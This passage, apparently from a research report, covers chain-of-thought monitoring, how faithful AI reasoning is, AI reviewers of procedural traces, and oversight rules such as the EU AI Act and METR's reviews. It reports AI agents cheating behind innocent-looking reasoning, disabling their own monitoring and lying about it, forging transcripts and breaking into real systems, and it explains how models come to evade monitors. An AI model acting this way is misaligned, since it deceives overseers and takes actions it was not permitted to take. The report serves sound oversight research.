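One analysis it accepted concerned null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in a computer's memory. The model argued that stray null characters would make a program underestimate the length of a text and then copy too much of it. That was wrong because the functions that measured the text and those that copied it all stopped at the same null character. The mistake was in the written analysis, but finding it required knowing how the functions work.

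Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions that required the jury to quote evidence from the code. The jury then labelled almost nothing as correct, which looks like a shift in its criterion rather than better detection. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on these analyses, so the task was difficult but not hopeless.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that the same model's stated reasoning reflected its real computation. When they removed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. They acknowledge that this is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness, but it is enough to show why a monitor's failure can't automatically be blamed on unfaithful reasoning.

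In the paper's other experiment, models answered factual questions that sometimes came with a hint about which answer an authority favoured, and a monitor had to identify the answers the hint had changed. The monitor did this correctly on a small set of cases. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the hint's effect inside the model failed, so nobody could confirm whether the reasoning was faithful.

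This monitor worked, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did as well, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the chain of thought helped the monitor.

### How much does the reasoning add?

A monitor's accuracy with access to reasoning therefore says little about the value of the reasoning. Researchers need to run the monitor without it as well. Davies and Bearman call the difference uplift:

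uplift = performance with actions and reasoning − performance with actions alone

They recommend that developers report results for monitors that see only a model's actions, only its reasoning, and both. OpenAI first included such a comparison in a standard model release with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own comparisons. The three use different tasks and measures, so their figures don't show whose models are easier to monitor.

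In one public comparison, Bercovich and colleagues tested a monitor on Terminal Wrench, their collection of programming tasks that AI agents either solved honestly or passed by cheating. The monitor's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.97 when it could read the agents' reasoning, according to Shiromani and Richter. Given one cheating run and one honest run, the monitor would rate the honest one as more suspicious about 8% of the time without the reasoning and 3% with it.

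That benefit looks modest, and other researchers have found that withholding the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy. If most misconduct is obvious from the actions, the reasoning may mainly give the monitor more to misread.

But averages over easy and hard cases are misleading here. In September, Brodsky (2026) reported in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour. The article seems to be based on research by Shiromani and Richter that came out a month earlier and used the Terminal Wrench tasks.

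Shiromani and Richter examined 1,095 cases of cheating. In about 77% of them, the actions revealed the cheating, for example when a command wrote the expected answer directly into the output file. In the other 23%, the commands looked legitimate, and a monitor that saw only actions missed the cheating. Monitors that also saw the agents' original reasoning caught nearly all of these cases too, but they missed most of them when the reasoning looked innocent.

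If a monitor stopped catching the cases that actions alone don't reveal but still caught all the others it had caught before, it would catch 77% of the cheating. A developer who reported only the total might conclude that the monitor had become somewhat worse, without noticing that it had stopped working wherever the reasoning was needed. Shiromani and Richter therefore want developers to report accuracy on those cases separately.

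The share of such cases ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on which action-only monitor the researchers used and what false-alarm rate they allowed. It also varied with the type of cheating. Reasoning was the main clue in 34% of cases where agents left work undone or did it only for show, but in 9% of those where they tampered with something. Lay readers similarly found it harder to notice a missing step in a chain of thought than a false one.

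Making the monitor more sceptical recovered little of the loss. Information from outside the agent's record helped more, which again supports using evidence that the agent didn't write.

These failures came from a controlled experiment, and a further test with live agents was more reassuring. Three models cheated on programming tasks as instructed, and a monitor with its threshold calibrated to each model's honest work caught all 127 cases, though 13 only narrowly. The monitor had not been used in the agents' training, so they had no chance to learn what it would miss.

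### What the hint tests showed

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether models mention the hints they use. In this kind of test, a model answers a question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The models often left it out. Models that had learned to cheat for a higher training score also rarely mentioned the cheating.

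Following a hint takes almost no work, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued later in 2025 that monitors can still use a model's chain of thought when the model needs it to complete a task. A model that can't work out a complicated plan without writing its steps can't easily hide the plan from a monitor that reads them.

This argument led researchers to measure whether a monitor catches the harmful behaviour. That matters more for oversight than whether the text mentions one known influence, which is what a hint test measures. The earnings agent could hide every influence on its decision to take the key, and a monitor could still catch it writing that it was about to do so.

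However, the argument doesn't cover simple misconduct. Making up a figure is easier than finding one, and many of the shortcuts that Shiromani and Richter studied didn't need an elaborate plan.

More recent work suggests that hidden influences remain a problem for monitors as well as for tests of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared models explicitly instructed to behave in a certain way with models under the same influence implicitly. Explicit instructions tended to appear in the reasoning, where the monitor often flagged them. Implicit influences still changed behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of four settings and 11 points lower in a third.

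The easiest way for developers to produce misbehaviour to test a monitor on is to tell a model to misbehave, but the monitor may then catch the model repeating its instructions in its reasoning. Misalignment that arises in training comes with no such instructions, so a detection rate measured on instructed misbehaviour could be much too high. The live agents in Shiromani and Richter's experiment were also following instructions to cheat.

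According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its own tests of recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. So later research hasn't refuted the 2025 result, but it has shown that omissions are harmless to a monitor in some cases and very damaging in others.

### Is written reasoning becoming weaker evidence?

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that monitoring models' written reasoning might be a fragile form of oversight and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the models it tested mostly couldn't control what appeared in their reasoning, which was good news for this kind of monitoring.

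Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was substantially harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman report that Astra was also substantially better than its predecessors at controlling its reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

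OpenAI then investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. The paper tracks two abilities that would make monitoring harder: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. OpenAI concedes that these are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

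AISI has measured the first ability with mathematics problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

This weakens the argument that a model must reveal any plan too complicated to carry out without writing. The argument still holds, but it applies only to plans beyond what the model can work out without writing, and that ability seems to have grown a great deal in one generation. Mathematics problems are only a rough guide to how well a model could plan misconduct. A long agent task may also depend on information the model discovers along the way and has to keep track of.

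OpenAI found that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lowering it is a basic aim of the first stage of training. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this connection in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If the connection holds, written reasoning becomes less dependable for monitors as a side effect of making models better in general, and developers can't prevent this just by avoiding some unusual practice.

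Developers have more choice about a model's architecture. Some designs let a model do more internal computation before it produces each piece of text. News reports say that Astra uses such a design, called a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this.

Models have also become better at the second ability, controlling the text of their reasoning. AISI explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models managed this more often than earlier ones. They still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

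Google DeepMind adjusted for length and reported that Gemini 4 Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, better than any other current model, so the comparison doesn't show that Argon's control is low. Even if Argon can obscure its reasoning, Google DeepMind found no spontaneous attempts to do so.

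Training can unintentionally make reasoning less informative. Cheng quotes Google DeepMind's analysis of a small experimental run in which the training process could reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. The share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of cheating in the solutions also became more common during the run.

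If a model loses reward for mentioning a shortcut, it can recover the reward by giving up either the shortcut or the mention, and the second may be easier to learn. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Penalising suspicious text can therefore reduce a monitor's alarms while the model's behaviour gets worse.

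Readability can decline too. OpenAI's report on an agent that disabled its own monitoring includes plain-language interpretations beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because the original was hard to follow. Davies and Bearman suggest tracking this with a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A high score would mean that a person could read the reasoning, which could still be false.

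There is some evidence that developers could reverse part of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The measure of informativeness is mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H(output) measures a reader's uncertainty about the output without the reasoning, and H(output | reasoning) measures the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The larger the difference, the more the reasoning reveals about the output. The calculation uses no monitor or list of forbidden words, so it doesn't directly reward the model for looking innocent.

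Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models that other kinds of training had made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But a monitor can use reasoning to predict an output without learning what is wrong with it. If the earnings agent writes "I'll put 4.2 billion in the revenue column," a monitor can predict exactly what it will enter but can't tell where the number came from.

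In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it published its warnings in May. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it.

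That forecast may be too confident. The proxies show that models are gaining the means to reveal less, but not how many harmful actions a monitor will miss. Monitors will still be able to see some of those actions without reading any reasoning. Still, the trend is hard to dispute, and a developer whose safety depends on catching actions that only the reasoning reveals has good reason to look for other evidence now.

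### When the reasoning is an account of checks

Some automated reviewers get a procedural trace, in which a model lists steps and checks that it may never have carried out. A long list of claimed checks could lead the reviewer to approve bad answers, much as written reasons made lay users more accepting.

Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with five language models as reviewers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Every request listed requirements for the restaurant, and each recommendation either met them all or failed exactly one.

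In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and modest prices. The flawed recommendation was too expensive. The reviewer also saw seven excerpts from customer reviews, and in one of them a customer complained about an $80 meal for two.

The recommendations came with one of four levels of trace, the lowest of which was no trace. A concise trace listed four general steps, and a detailed one went through the requirements individually. The fullest trace added a claim that the assistant had re-examined the evidence on one requirement and confirmed that the restaurant met it. This claim was false for flawed recommendations. Chen and colleagues wrote the traces from templates, so all five reviewers saw the same text.

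They also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Without the name, a reviewer could read about an $80 meal but not know which restaurant served it. Each reviewer judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgements.

The table gives the combined results for unlabelled evidence. As before, a higher d′ means better detection and a lower c means readier rejection.

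| Trace | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Fullest, with the extra claim of checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The reviewers caught almost every flawed answer at every level, and in 98% of those cases they correctly named the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet. But longer traces made them reject many more sound answers, and the loss of accuracy came entirely from these false alarms.

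False alarms rose most between the concise and detailed traces, then levelled off even though the fullest trace was longer, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. Chen and colleagues suggest that each claim of a completed check gives the reviewer something else to verify, and that some reviewers treat a claim they can't confirm as a reason to reject.

Labeling the evidence partly solved the problem. The table shows the percentage of sound answers each reviewer rejected with no trace and with the fullest trace.

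| Reviewer | Unlabelled evidence | Labelled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | no significant change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | no significant change |

When the evidence had no labels, about 60% of reviewers' reasons for wrongly rejecting an answer were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That complaint disappeared when labels were added, but false alarms still rose with the length of the trace for three of the reviewers. In many of the remaining cases, a reviewer rejected a restaurant because no excerpt confirmed one of the requirements.

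Chen and colleagues describe the two Claude models as barely affected. The models' increases of 8 and 11 points with unlabelled evidence weren't statistically significant, but with only 19 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both models also come from the same developer, so the comparison can't show why they were less affected.

Confidence would help a firm find false alarms from some reviewers but not others. Gemma's average confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected an answer than when it correctly accepted one. Qwen's was almost the same in both cases, at 94.4 out of 100 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances. A firm that sent only Qwen's less confident rejections to a person would hardly reduce the damage from false alarms.

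Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common flaws are and how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. With unlabelled evidence, detailed traces reduced missed flaws from 1.4% to zero and raised false alarms by 21 percentage points. If half of all answers are flawed, as in the experiment, Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile once a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one answer in a hundred is flawed, the same rates imply that a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful.

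### How far the trace experiment reaches

The reviewer could always see the evidence that disproved a flawed recommendation. For example, a trace could describe the restaurant as cheap, but the reviewer could still read the complaint about the $80 meal. The experiment therefore shows that these reviewers didn't trust a trace over evidence they could see. It doesn't test whether a trace can hide an error when that evidence is missing or buried in a long record.

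The nearly perfect hit rates also limit what d′ can show. In the unlabelled condition, reviewers made about 285 judgements of flawed answers at each level of trace. They missed about four with no trace and none with detailed traces. When there are no misses, the ordinary formula makes d′ infinite, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction, which largely determines the value in the table. They found no loss of sensitivity, but the task was so easy that a real loss might not have appeared.

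The earnings agent's trace would be a harder test. A reviewer that read "I cross-checked the figures against two filings" and had both filings could discover that the figures weren't in them. With only the table and the trace, it would see nothing that contradicted either. It might still reject the table as unconfirmed, as Qwen often rejected sound recommendations, but it would then reject accurate tables too.

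Chen and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show that AI reviewers are less gullible than people, because no people took part. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, lay users accepted more wrong answers when they saw reasons, but they were answering different questions and didn't have the disproving evidence on the screen. Chen and colleagues warned their reviewers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to check its claims against the evidence. People with the same instructions and the same restaurant reviews might have behaved much as the models did.

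Chen and colleagues suggest labelling evidence and keeping traces short, or withholding the trace from the reviewer. For a restaurant recommendation, withholding the trace does very little harm, because the reviewer already has everything it needs. The same policy could be harmful if a developer applied it to raw chains of thought, because monitors would miss the cases that only the reasoning reveals.

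In practice, written reasoning can be hard to distinguish from a procedural trace. Some developers release a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and Li and colleagues warn that summaries can remove hesitation and changes of mind while making the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. For example, a summary might turn an agent's note that "this key isn't ours" into "the agent obtained access to the data source". A monitor that received the second sentence would be reading something much closer to a procedural trace, even if it was labelled as reasoning.

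## What can regulators learn from explanations of an AI system?

Regulators usually get even less than a summary of a model's reasoning, because they rely mostly on the company's own documents. A company could truthfully state in a filing that the earnings agent "retrieves financial data from external sources and operates under automated monitoring", even if the agent logs in with stolen keys.

To decide whether the firm may sell the agent, a regulator needs to know how often the agent misbehaves and how much harm results. A regulator may also need to judge whether the firm looks for this kind of theft and fixes it, or whether the engineer overseeing the agent would notice it. The answers can differ, since an agent may have behaved well so far at a firm where nobody reads the logs.

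None of the experiments described so far recruited regulators. Officials who read company filings for a living may be harder to persuade than online workers, who accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with written reasons. But officials often can't check what they read either. Their main advantage is the legal power to demand more documents, decide what those documents must contain, and fine a company for misleading answers.

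### One decision or a whole system

A bank can accurately explain that its software rejected a loan applicant because of a low income and a late payment, but that explanation may reveal nothing about how the software will treat the next thousand applicants. A safety case, by contrast, argues that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "this agent will not misuse credentials when it researches companies for customers", breaks it into smaller claims and offers evidence for each. The stated use matters because tests in a sealed environment may not support the claim once the agent has access to the open internet.

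AI developers have only recently started writing such arguments. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, which it judged to be very low but not fully negligible. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* calls this the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a much larger example, at 186 pages. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and then lists limitations. It argues, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about does little expected harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from what remains. It also claims that Anthropic's list of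 ways things could go wrong is good enough.

This layout lets a reader challenge one step without disputing the whole argument. It can also make the argument look stronger than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against it, the combined risk is 1%, but only if the 10% failure rate still holds for a misaligned model. Suppose both estimates come from tests that the model recognised as tests. A model that behaved well only because it noticed the test might also know how to get past the safeguards, and the risk could then be close to 10%. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

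The report also contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment of Claude models. The review may be useful as criticism, but a regulator could hardly count it as independent evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has three provisions on explanation and oversight that apply to "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components of regulated products. An agent that compiles company earnings for investors would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if a bank used it to judge whether people could repay their loans.

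| Provision | Whom it serves | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Instructions on abilities, limits, known risks and how to interpret the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |

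Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

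Article 13 could expose misalignment only indirectly. The company that built the system has to describe the system's known risks, but it can't describe a tendency it hasn't found. The instructions must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, which may be more useful. A bank that followed them might find the login with a stolen key even if the company didn't know about the problem.

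Article 14 comes closest to addressing the overreliance studied in the experiments. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They must also be able to detect anomalies, disregard the output and stop the system. According to Gaube and colleagues, these requirements are meant to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

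A regulator could easily mistake that illusion for compliance. Training slides about automation bias and a screenshot of a stop button would show that the bank had thought about Article 14, but not how many flawed outputs its staff catch. The Article sets no minimum for this. To measure it, someone would have to plant errors in the staff's ordinary work and count how many they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

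*Article 86* gives people affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the organisation that made it, so the regulator receives nothing directly. The organisation may not know what drove the model, and an accurate account of "the main elements" of a refusal could leave out how the agent obtained the data. But applicants know things about themselves that no auditor does. If a bank says it refused a loan because of a bankruptcy that never happened, the applicant can see at once that the agent made a mistake or invented the bankruptcy. Many such complaints could show a regulator where to look.

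The practical value of this right today is less clear. The 2026 regulation did not change Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the timetable in Article 113. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, someone refused a loan may struggle to show that the right covers them.

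### What frontier developers must report

Separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models have applied in the EU since August 2025. These companies must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary 2025 code of practice adds detail. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report must cover the risk of losing control of the model, so it is in effect a safety case addressed to a regulator.

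California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

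California requires developers to report a fairly pure form of misalignment, in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. They must report it if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitoring and then falsely reported that the monitoring was still active comes close to this kind of deception. The developer would judge, at least at first, whether the incident meets the other conditions.

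The earnings agent's misconduct would probably not be reported to either authority. Both sets of rules concentrate on serious harm, such as deaths, injuries, major property damage or the failure of critical infrastructure, and one stolen key and a table of invented figures fall well short of that. This focus keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also lets developers keep small incidents to themselves, and these are often the earliest evidence that a model has a bad tendency.

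The AI Office can go beyond what a company volunteers. Under the 2026 regulation, it can inspect companies whose AI systems it supervises directly. It can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they cooperate.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has done roughly what a regulator would have to do with a safety case, though it can't stop a release. Its reviewers know far more about AI than most officials would, so they probably learn more from such a document than most readers could.

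The review that bears most directly on misalignment is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

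Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Regulators need to know why a model is safe as much as whether it is. If it is safe because its safeguards work, a more capable successor with the same safeguards might be safe too, but if it is safe only because it can't yet do much harm, the conclusion doesn't carry over to a more capable model. A regulator who knows only that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low has learned very little about later models.

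The doubt about Anthropic's methods makes the verdict less informative even for the present model. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same tests would probably have given the same result for a dangerous model.

After reading the withheld examples, the reviewers (Jurkovic and colleagues) changed their minds about one part of the case. They now thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, because a detailed description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But without them, members of the public who read the report carefully and reasoned well would still have thought too highly of the monitoring.

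METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that AI could automate research and speed up progress beyond anyone's control.

| Anthropic's conclusion | What METR could use | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: very low risk from automated research | The report and some non-public material | The report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| August 2026: low risk from misalignment | The internal version of the report | Probably right, but mainly because capabilities are limited |
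| August 2026: low risk from automated research | The private report and extensive non-public data | Right, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The February verdict comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and the last one comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The reviews show that a competent reader can accept a safety case's conclusion and still find something important wrong with the case. A licensing system that asks reviewers only for a yes or a no would miss such flaws. The reviews can't show how much the extra data helped, because they differ in subject and date as well as in access.

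### Selective disclosure

Companies write all these documents about themselves and can leave out whatever looks bad. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's August report, where the reader has to trust the company to be "not silently omitting the worst of it".

An omission can do a lot of damage even when every statement in a report is true. Suppose a safe agent would pass 95% of a firm's tests and an unsafe one 70%. The firm runs 20 tests, and its report describes five that the agent passed. If the firm picked those five before seeing the results, they are good evidence. Five passes are 4.6 times as likely from a safe agent as from an unsafe one:

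(0.95 / 0.70)⁵ ≈ 4.6

If a firm runs 20 tests and then picks five passes to report, those passes are almost no evidence of safety, because an unsafe agent would almost certainly have passed at least five too. If the firm must report all 20 results and the agent passed 14, that outcome is about 650 times as likely from an unsafe agent as from a safe one. So a regulator can learn more by setting rules about which results a firm must report than by carefully reading the results the firm chose.

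Anthropic's report does include admissions that a company bent on looking good would have left out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that guards against help with chemical and biological weapons. thezvi discusses other admissions, including that training had put a good deal of grading pressure on models' written reasoning, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

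These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, but a regulator can't learn from them how much is missing. A candid company and one that withholds its worst problems could publish very similar reports. Competition adds to the difficulty, because the company that admits the most problems may look the least safe.

Fines for misleading statements discourage lies and some omissions, but only if someone eventually discovers them. Regulators and evaluators have also tried to rely less on the company's account by looking at the evidence themselves, running their own tests and collecting records of what has gone wrong.

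### Inspecting the evidence

Outside reviewers can have different levels of access. For its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Asking questions is better than only reading because the reviewer chooses the subject, but the company still writes the answers. Inspection goes further by letting the reviewer see the transcripts or run the model.

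Preparing material for an inspector can reveal problems before the inspector has looked at anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found nothing else as serious.

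Anthropic's July account was wrong because the company didn't know its own records well enough. Nothing suggests that it hid the fourth incident, but an official who read the account could not have spotted the mistake. The much larger search was also limited, because a Claude model was judging transcripts of other Claude models.

More simply, a regulator could pick the logs at random. If the earnings agent takes a stranger's key in one of every 50 runs, a sample of 150 logs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one theft (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Somebody would still have to recognise the theft, but the firm would have no say in which logs the regulator saw.

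Even first-hand evidence can be poor if the model helped to write it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

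The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of the model's internal activity. He concedes that the tools for studying it are still immature. But a regulator that may want to use such tools later would have to require companies to preserve the model as well as the transcripts.

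Access usually comes with conditions on what the inspector may say. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence. Everyone else has to rely on METR's account, though METR has less to gain than Anthropic. Even METR couldn't settle every question, because much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

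Not everyone agrees that METR is independent enough, either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants.

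The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. It supports giving a public body the same access by law and doesn't count against inspection itself. The charge of bias is harder to reconcile with METR's record of publicly telling Anthropic that its reports were inadequate. METR also ran a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But all four companies had agreed to take part, and a regulator also needs access to companies that would rather refuse.

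### Independent tests and incident records

An outside body that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the company to report everything it found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this on 4 August, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October.

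A figure like nine out of 43 is more useful to a regulator than a paragraph on the company's commitment to safety. With only 43 runs, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. AISI also switched on internet access and ran the model without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

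Incident records avoid that last problem, because they describe what models did when nobody had planned to catch them. But someone has to notice the incident and report it, and developers aren't always the first to notice. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026. A regulator that collected reports only from developers could have missed the attack, so it makes sense to accept reports from victims and outside researchers too.

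Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that inspectors are ready to "verify" or "audit" anything. Financial auditors check company accounts against agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that standards can develop from open argument instead of the private judgement of a few evaluators.

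Publishing explanations of an AI system without redactions would let regulators draw on the criticism of many experts. But some of the reasons companies give for redaction are sound, since the details of a weak monitor are useful to anyone who wants to get past it. A regulator with legal powers could see such details in confidence and require the company to publish the rest.

### Who is responsible if nobody can tell what the model was doing?

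Regulators and courts also use explanations after harm has occurred to decide who should be held responsible. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines this kind of accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice scrutability for better capabilities. In one incident they list, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

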